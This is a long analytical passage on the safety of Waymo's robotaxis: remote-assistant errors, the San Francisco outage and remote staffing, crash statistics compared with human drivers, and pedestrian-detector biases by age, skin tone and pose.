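This failure differs from the one in the recall. The NTSB describes a car that stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant, and moved only after receiving a wrong answer. Even if the November update worked as Waymo intended, it might not have prevented this. In the formula *h* = *f* × *p*, the wrong answer probably belongs in the extra term for harm that overseers cause, because the car was standing safely until the answer came. But Waymo's software sometimes sends a question when the car could proceed without an answer, so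 this car might have driven on anyway.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant said no. The question may have contributed, because it combines two questions. An assistant who could not tell whether the vehicle was a school bus might answer "No", and so might one who could see the bus but not its lights. The passing traffic could also have misled the assistant by making it look as if the bus's signals were off. A delayed picture, which Markey's report raises as a possibility, seems unlikely to be the reason, because the bus appears to have kept its arms out the whole time and a picture a second old would have shown the same thing.

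The software did not reject the answer, although every company in Markey's inquiry had assured him that its cars ignore dangerous advice. As in the cyclist example, if an assistant suggests a path and the sensors detect someone in it, the software has independent evidence that the advice is bad. But the car requested help with the bus because its own evidence had not settled whether the signals were active, so the software had little basis for rejecting the reply. Such checks protect against advice that would lead to a visible collision, but much less against a wrong interpretation of a scene.

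Software could still allow for error by requiring more evidence to move than to stay, such as the same answer from two assistants. Passing a school bus too early can kill a child, whereas waiting a minute too long annoys other drivers. If each assistant were wrong once in 100 answers, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a poor picture or a confusing question would mislead both. Each request would also take up two people.

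### Did the recall work?

The NTSB is also aware of a Waymo incident in Austin on 14 January, which involved a school bus on a route for children with special needs. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another, RQ26006, into whether the recall was adequate. The new investigation covers 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

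The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the update and NHTSA's announcement. If, to use invented numbers, the cars had passed 20 buses in the 9 school weeks before the update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% of the incidents would have come afterwards, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Even so, 30 incidents would be far too many for a defect that Waymo had reported as corrected. Some of the actual incidents after the update could also have had other causes, like the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street, and NHTSA intends to identify them.

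Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but citations don't capture every illegal pass. A car gets one only if a camera or a police officer records it, and the period includes the summer school holidays. The Atlanta reports came from people who happened to see the cars. Waymo's own logs would be a better measure, provided the software detects when a car has passed a bus illegally. Later in 2026, another Waymo fix failed to keep its cars from entering closed freeway lanes.

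Waymo also said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that the cars have been perhaps ten times worse, and calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that put illegal passings in the United States at about 39.3 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to one passing every 84,000 miles. At that rate, the 19 violations in Austin would correspond to 1.6 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars did better than this average if they drove more than that in Austin during those months, and ten times worse if they drove only 160,000 miles.

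The national average is a poor basis for comparison because it includes driving at night, at weekends and on motorways, when drivers don't meet school buses. A fair comparison would count encounters with stopped buses, which Austin's bus cameras could record for both human drivers and robotaxis. Until someone makes that count, neither Waymo's claim nor Koopman's deserves much weight.

A reader of Koopman's post said the debate has the wrong focus, and suggested that robotaxis are worth accepting if they are much safer overall, even if they are worse in a few rare situations. That may be true, but Austin had not asked Waymo to leave. The school district wanted the cars to keep away from schools for a few hours on school days, which would have reduced any general safety benefit only slightly. Koopman adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars for those hours, or used bus-tracking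 apps to avoid the buses.

He also argues in his post that if the fault had been there for years, Waymo should have found it, and if it was new, the safe miles behind the company's claims were driven by different software. In its recall filing, Waymo dates the behaviour to the August release, which means the fault was new. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before that release.

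### The night the signals went dark

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than the assistants could answer them.

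Waymo's cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The number of cars involved may be lower, because one car could stop several times. A video played at a city hearing showed fire engines and public buses stuck behind the stopped cars.

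Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and in two cases first responders had to move a car.

Waymo also has a telephone line for the emergency services, which failed the same evening. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. So when the remote assistants could not get a car out of the way, firefighters had trouble reaching anyone else who could.

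Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, without incident according to a company statement reported by KQED. The cars' caution was reasonable at each junction, but the company had not prepared for thousands of signals going dark at once.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

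The number of assistants busy at any moment is the number of cars multiplied by how often each car requests help and by how long each request takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which occupies about 8 people. If a power failure turns off the traffic signals, each car might request help every five minutes, and each request might take two minutes because the junctions are jammed and harder to judge. Requests would then be 12 times as frequent and take 4 times as long, so the same 1,000 cars would occupy 400 people.

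If only 70 people are available, they can finish 2,100 requests an hour, and each car gets an answer about once every 29 minutes. It spends two of those minutes being helped, three driving to the next dark signal, and the remaining 24 standing still. Stopped cars also add to the delay by blocking the junction and making the next car's request harder to answer.

Most plans for staffing a call centre rely on requests being independent. If 3,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about 25 people are busy on average, and 70 on duty leave a comfortable margin for random variation. In a power failure the requests are no longer independent, because the same event affects every car in the area. Past outages are also a poor guide, because the number of requests depends on both how many cars are on the road and how many dark traffic signals each one meets. Doubling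 both produces four times the work. Waymo's fleet had grown since the company designed the checks, and this outage was larger than the earlier ones.

At the hearing on 2 March 2026, city supervisors asked whether the assistants in the Philippines had made matters worse. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said their location had played no part. He is probably right, since the length of a queue depends on how many people are answering and hardly at all on where they are. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for large incidents but could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

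Extra staff can only be part of the solution. In the invented example, the company would have to find 330 more trained people within minutes or pay them to sit idle for most of the year. Reducing the number of requests would help more. If each car sent only one request an hour during the outage, and each request still took two minutes, 33 people would be enough. Waymo chose this approach and now sends its cars information about power failures so that they cross dark junctions with fewer checks.

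After the change, the software makes some decisions alone that it used to share with remote assistants. The 7,000 crossings are modest evidence that it can do this, but Waymo has not said how many of them followed a confirmation from an assistant. If assistants approved most of the difficult crossings, the record shows how well the cars and assistants performed together, and is weaker evidence of how well the cars perform alone.

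A company can also make waiting less harmful by having the car pull over before its request reaches a person, so that it blocks no one however long the queue is. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that the standards should require this kind of precaution. He wants SAE to set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", or stable stop. He accepts that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for an assistant, but he questions whether one that merely pauses in a traffic lane qualifies. Pulling over can be dangerous after a collision, as the Cruise crash showed, but a car waiting at a dark signal has usually not been in one.

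Koopman and Cummings want operators to obtain further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis (2025). "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem", Koopman said. An earthquake could knock out the mobile network along with the traffic signals. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can drive on until it finds a place to pull over, though it might not find one in streets full of stopped traffic.

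### Is the car safe without its assistants?

The companies follow a 2023 guide by an industry consortium, under which a remote assistant may inform the software but may not perform any safety-critical part of the driving. In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its policies and practices match the guide. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedure, but it does not show how often assistants are wrong.

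Koopman rejects this distinction in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Assistants may have to interpret a traffic signal, decide whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, or judge whether a car can move after hitting something. He considers these life-and-death decisions, whatever the company calls them.

In his main example, from January 2024, a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light after an assistant wrongly told it to proceed. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. There were no reports of injuries. This case and the Austin one show that an assistant's wrong answer can get through the software's checks and put other people at risk.

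The companies' claim that a car is safe without its assistants covers two situations, one in which nobody answers the car and one in which somebody answers wrongly. The San Francisco power failure offers some support for the claim in the first situation, because cars that got no answer mostly stood still, and a stationary car rarely injures anyone directly. But it can hold up an ambulance, which the companies' definition of safety leaves out. In the second situation, the evidence favours Koopman. A car that relies on a wrong answer is less safe than one that never asked and stayed where it was.

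If assistants affect safety, someone has to be responsible for their mistakes. Koopman points out that software cannot be, and a court might not be able to reach an assistant who works abroad. He strongly opposes making assistants liable for negligent advice, because they would then serve as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. He prefers to make the manufacturer liable for any negligent driving while its software is engaged, and to treat accepting bad advice as a fault in the software. He would also require assistants to hold a suitable licence and work within reach of the law, and companies to record who took part in each exchange.

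The Austin incident supports his preference. The assistant gave the answer, but Waymo wrote the question, chose what the assistant could see and decided how much one "No" would count. Waymo also judges its assistants on both speed and accuracy, and it decertifies them immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. Retraining may prevent the same person from repeating an error, but if the question was confusing, the next assistant will still receive it in the same form.

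Koopman goes further and says that either the computer or a human driver should be fully in charge at any moment, with a safety driver in the car if neither the software nor a remote driver can cope. This seems too strict. A car that has stopped at an unusual road closure can safely wait for advice, and putting a safety driver in every car would bring back the problem of inattention that contributed to the death in Tempe. Making the manufacturer liable would still allow remote assistance and would give the company a reason to improve it.

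### Testing the assistants along with the car

A company that relies on assistants has to test them and the software as one system. It could show assistants recordings of school buses with the lights on and off, at different distances and partly hidden by traffic, and count the wrong answers in each condition. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training and samples live answers for quality, so it presumably has much of this data, but its letter to Markey gives no error rate. A company could also try several wordings of the question on the same recordings to see whether "is this a school bus with active signals?" causes mistakes that two separate questions would avoid.

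Engineers can also give the software wrong answers on purpose in simulation. They might say that a school bus's signals are inactive when its stop arm is out, or that a red light is green, and see which answers the car rejects. Waymo says it checks before every release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The Austin case shows why Waymo should also check that they reject false statements about a scene.

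Staffing needs a separate test, which can be run entirely in simulation. The simulation can switch off a third of a city's traffic signals, drive the whole fleet through the city and send the cars' requests to a model of the assistants' queue. Waymo knew from smaller outages how often its cars requested confirmation at dark signals. It could have used that rate, the size of the fleet and the number of assistants on duty to estimate in advance how large an outage they could handle.

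## Waymo's crash record without a driver, and how many miles would prove it

Waymo's wrong answer in Austin and its stranded cars in San Francisco were failures within a very large amount of driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company calculates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes over the same distance. This record is the strongest evidence for removing the human driver, but it is better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before having none is much evidence of safety.

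### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that people die in a fleet's crashes at a true rate of *r* deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for a small *r* is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ. A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death may have a rate below *r*, or it may have been lucky. Statisticians claim 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* if a fleet with rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of such luck:

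e⁻ʳⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph, and would take Waymo's fleet 16 months at 4 million miles a week. The death rate has since ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the highest of those rates, the fleet would need about 214 million miles.

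Injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so judging a fleet's injury rate takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles. A fleet that matched human drivers would average about eight injuries in 10 million miles, so having none would be strong evidence that a fleet was safer. But it would have a 90% chance of having no deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence that a fleet was safer.

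The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that a car with a 20% lower death rate is better than the average driver. Waymo's present fleet would take more than 50 years to drive that far, although a larger advantage would take much less time to prove.

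### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's researchers published comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* after 7.1 million miles (2024) and 56.7 million miles (2025). The company now updates the results on its website.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required operators of self-driving cars to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The counts for human drivers come from police records in the counties where Waymo drives. The researchers exclude freeways and restrict the human figures to passenger vehicles. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash once would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers even if it were equally safe.

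The researchers then adjust for where Waymo drives. As a made-up example, suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is three crashes per million miles. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is five. A Waymo rate of one would be 67% below the unadjusted benchmark and 80% below the adjusted one.

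The table gives the results through June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals are rough calculations that account only for random variation.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
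| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where 93 were expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, where 65 were expected. The largest reduction was at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below the expected number and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

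The counting rules leave out some harm. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls without touching it, the crash does not count. Waymo says it excludes these crashes because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that made no contact. The rules also exclude cases where a car drives past a school bus or blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

The serious-injury result is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this group only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the severity, and lists the others as unknown. If two of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 91%, but a few missing reports affect this result more than those in the other rows.

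### Checks from outside the company

Waymo has a stake in these results. It says that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the mileage and crash lists and repeat the calculation. Peer reviewers rarely check whether a company left out a crash, but omitting one would break a federal rule, which gives Waymo a strong reason to report them all.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the IIHS, the insurers' research body. People leave many minor crashes unreported, and Waymo allows for this by scaling up the injury count for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead read the written accounts of self-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the software driving, they kept 159, including those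 they marked "maybe". Sixty-four of the 159 involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that time and had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower. In seven more Waymo crashes, nobody knew how badly people were hurt. Counting all the unknown cases as injuries, for both Waymo and human drivers, would shrink the 81% reduction to about 75%.

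The agreement with Waymo's own 82% is reassuring because the two methods count crashes so differently. Teoh and colleagues found less than half as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo does, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, yet the ratio between the two rates is almost the same. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

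Operators also write the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify similar accounts and compared its answers with the coded parts of the reports. In 26 crashes the coded damage indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the model identified this from the written account in only seven. Jang therefore used the coded damage to study rear-end crashes. In those crashes, self-driving cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. This result does not depend on the operators' wording, which may flatter their cars.

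Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, and Waymo studied claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers generally, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. Claims data also include some crashes that people don't report to the police, but they miss those that drivers settle privately.

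These results apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Other operators do not publish enough mileage for the same comparison.

### Which human drivers, on which streets?

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo answers that its figures measure how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are now. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

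Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. As a rough estimate, suppose that better drivers crashed at half the average rate. Compared with them, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would become 64%, and its 95% reduction in serious ones would become 90%. Drivers would need a crash rate several times lower than the average to match Waymo's.

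The choice of streets matters as much. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3. Waymo raises its figure by almost half to allow for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap is probably geographical, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is the better match in principle, but it depends on a model of where people drive. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, and the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer.

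Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but the share may differ in the cities where it operates. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

The effects of weather and time of day are harder to judge. Waymo's cities get little snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in it. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. This may make its record look worse by comparison, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

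The crash record provides the least evidence about freeways, which both Waymo and the IIHS excluded. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into closed construction zones, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports. Waymo's record on city streets does not address that concern.

### Deaths, and software that keeps changing

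Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024. Over the same period, drivers on comparable roads had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet that matched the human rate of 2.2 would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

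The evidence could be much stronger now. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a total of zero or one would be good evidence that its cars are safer. Waymo's dashboard does not give this total because it groups deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result for fatal crashes. The company also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Publishing the number of deaths would be more useful, even with a wide interval around it.

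No one can safely infer the death rate from the injury rate. The larger fall in serious crashes is encouraging, but a rare fault can kill without first causing many small crashes. For example, the fault that made a Cruise taxi drag a pedestrian would not have shown up in a count of minor collisions.

The zero-failure rule assumes that *r* stays the same while the miles accumulate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. If the count restarted with every release, no release would be in use long enough to prove anything about deaths. Waymo replies that studies of older safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, also combined several versions, and that most of its miles are recent. It had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it drove more than a third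 of the total in the next six months. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, which suggests that including the older miles does not make the current rate look lower than it is.

The falling average crash rate is only a partial answer, because an average over many releases can stay low even when one release has a new and dangerous fault. The August 2025 release made cars drive past school buses, but this did not show up in the crash rate because none of the cars hit a child.

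In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it before it drove. Developers already have other evidence, and the miles add to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests leave engineers 80% sure that a new release has a tenth of the human death rate and 20% sure that it is no better than people. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 91% sure of the lower rate. This is a more sensible way to assess a modest software update, but the result depends heavily on the initial 80%, which the company has to justify with tests.

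### Empty cars and remote staff

Waymo's cars often drive empty, on the way to a passenger or a charger. These trips lower the injury rate without avoiding any crashes, because there is no one in the car to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe crashes across all driverless operators, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity.

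Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is a good reply because it shows the same reduction in a measure that does not depend on passengers. Empty cars do lower the injury count, but the effect is limited. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars. If those crashes had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied cars, Waymo would have had roughly 40% more injury crashes, and an 82% reduction would have become about 75%.

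The crash record reflects the combined work of the software and the remote assistants, who Waymo says have been part of the design from the start. It supports removing the person from the driver's seat, but it cannot show how the cars would perform without remote help.

### The child in Santa Monica

Statistics cannot be used to judge whether a car behaved well in a particular crash, so Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober and already looking at the danger. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company described its aim as a benchmark that reflects how a "nominal safe driver" behaves. This avoids the weakness of using the average driver as a benchmark, but it has its own limits, as a collision in California illustrates.

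On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo let out a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica and drove on with no one inside. Five cars were queueing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her with its right front corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and had minor injuries. These preliminary facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistant called the emergency services, which Cruise's staff had not done in San Francisco.

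The NTSB has not said how far away the car was when the girl came into view. Suppose it was 6 metres, and that any braking is firm, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Speed | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 17 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits her at about 5 mph |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 1 second | Hits her at 17 mph |
| The same person, driving more slowly | 10 mph | 1 second | Stops just short of her |

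The first two rows show the kind of comparison a model driver allows. If the software and the model driver start at the same speed and see the child at the same moment, the one that reacts sooner does less harm. Reacting sooner is an advantage software has even over a good driver.

That comparison doesn't test whether the car's speed was right, because the model driver starts at the same speed, as the third row shows. The limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 12 metres before that point, and parents were dropping off their children at that hour. A careful person might have slowed down on seeing the queue, or noticed a car door opening before the girl appeared. To test this, investigators would need to know how fast people actually drive past that school at that hour, though some certainly drive faster than the Waymo did.

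Even a complete reconstruction would settle only one case. The girl's collision is presumably among the seven pedestrian crashes with injuries in Waymo's figures, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. That total is much better evidence than a reconstruction of how often Waymo's cars hit people, though a reconstruction would be more useful for judging whether they should slow down more near schools. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating the collision.

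### Would a person in the seat have made the record better?

All of these studies compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers. A company deciding whether to remove its safety drivers also needs to compare the car driving alone with the same car supervised by a trained person. Nobody has published that comparison for Waymo's current software, because the company reports its mileage only for cars without a driver.

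Among reportable crashes in the IIHS data, the self-driving car struck the other party in 11 of 64 cases when a Waymo had no driver, but in only 4 of 53 when a self-driving car of any company had a person at the wheel. Safety drivers may have been preventing crashes that the car would have caused, while doing little about other cars hitting theirs from behind. But the two groups involved different companies and software, and without the supervised mileage we can't tell which group crashed more often. In the 2024 San Francisco comparison, supervised test cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers and more often than driverless Waymos, probably in part because companies supervise the cars they trust least.

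*AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), by the security writer Schneier, presents two opposing views of how to act on such evidence. A neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that self-driving cars have reached that point. Critics who have written a book on the industry reply that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by saying that patients die anyway.

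The second argument is wrong about drug trials, which compare deaths among treated patients with deaths among patients who did not get the treatment. The first does not account for the fact that Waymo has run no trial. Waymo chose the cities, the streets and when to remove the driver, and its system changes every few months, unlike a drug's formula. Still, a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes, found by several methods, is too large for these weaknesses to explain. It is a good reason to let Waymo continue without drivers on the city streets where it achieved that record.

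Waymo's crash record does not justify removing the drivers from another company's cars. Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them, and Waymo did not. It collected most of its evidence of safety after removing the drivers, when passengers and other road users were already exposed to the risk. A new company, or Waymo on a new kind of road, has to rely on evidence from tests when it first decides whether to remove the driver.

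## Pedestrian and rare-object test sets: who and what detectors miss

Before a company removes the driver, it can run its detector on street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and count how many the detector misses. Developers often summarize the result as one average miss rate. A detector can have a low average and still do badly on a small subset of pedestrians, so testers also divide the pedestrians into groups, called slices, and score each slice separately.

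Suppose a pedestrian test set is 95% adults and 5% children, and the detector misses 5% of the adults and 25% of the children. The average miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, only one point above the adult rate, although the detector misses children five times as often. Cutting the adult miss rate from 5% to 4% would lower the average by 0.95 points, and cutting the child miss rate from 25% to 5% would lower it by 1 point. A team that looks only at the average therefore has almost no reason to prefer the improvement for children.

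### Children, skin tone and body position

In the best-known test of this kind, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues at King's College London and other universities ran eight detectors from the research literature on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. A pedestrian counted as detected if the area shared by the detector's box and the data set's box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

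On average, the eight detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults, and every one did worse on children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, about 3%, so the overall miss rate was about 27.5%, barely above the adult rate. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse performance on children.

Developers choosing between detectors should compare their miss rates for children directly, because a detector with a wider gap between children and adults can still miss fewer children. A detector called PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 17 points. Another, Faster R-CNN, had a wider gap of 21 points but missed only 7% of adults and 28% of children. Developers should still treat a wide gap as a sign that something needs fixing.

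Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because both children and the people the detectors missed tended to take up less of the image. A 1.1-metre child at 38 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 60 metres. If a detector can only find people who appear at least that tall, it finds the child 22 metres later. A car at 40 mph needs about 23 metres to stop once it brakes hard, which leaves it 2.1 seconds to respond to the adult but only 0.8 seconds for the child.

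The finding on skin tone attracted as much attention but has not held up. In the 2023 version of the study, the eight detectors missed an average of 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. Two of the detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of this difference, with gaps of 31 and 28 percentage points. The average gap for the other six was 0.2 points.

The researchers later revised the study and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the new version, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, much as before, but the skin-tone gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. In dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet now missed dark-skinned pedestrians slightly less often than light-skinned ones. Claims that the study found a large difference by skin tone rely on the earlier figures, which the researchers have replaced.

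Body position affects how likely detectors are to miss a pedestrian, so it is worth checking alongside age and skin tone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The data set already marked each person's joints, so a program could sort people by pose without more hand labelling. The detectors were more likely to miss people standing side-on, with their legs together or with their arms straight. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it, so the weakness with side-on poses affects people in particular danger.

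Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher for people with a hidden left ankle than for people whose left ankle was visible. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors, the difference was about 9 points. A hidden ankle usually means more of the leg is hidden too, so the ankle itself may not be the cause. Children often step out from between parked cars, which hide their legs.

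The threshold also affects the results. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's overall miss rate from 34% to 61%, but Cascade R-CNN's only from 6% to 11%. A miss rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

A set of street images contains only what somebody happened to record, but testers can also stage situations. The insurers' research body IIHS did this to find out whether clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians also helps automatic brakes detect them. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) sent an adult-sized dummy across a road at night while each of three model-year 2023 cars approached at 25 mph. With low beams on, they tested all 24 combinations of two crossing directions, three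 levels of street lighting and four outfits, running each combination up to three times.

One outfit was black clothing with reflective strips on the joints and limbs, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving body at night. The table gives the average reduction in speed before reaching the dummy for the two cars that did badly. Lux is a unit of illumination, and American federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

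| Outfit | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | None without street lighting, some with it | 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux |
| White | None without street lighting, some with it | About 34%, whatever the lighting |
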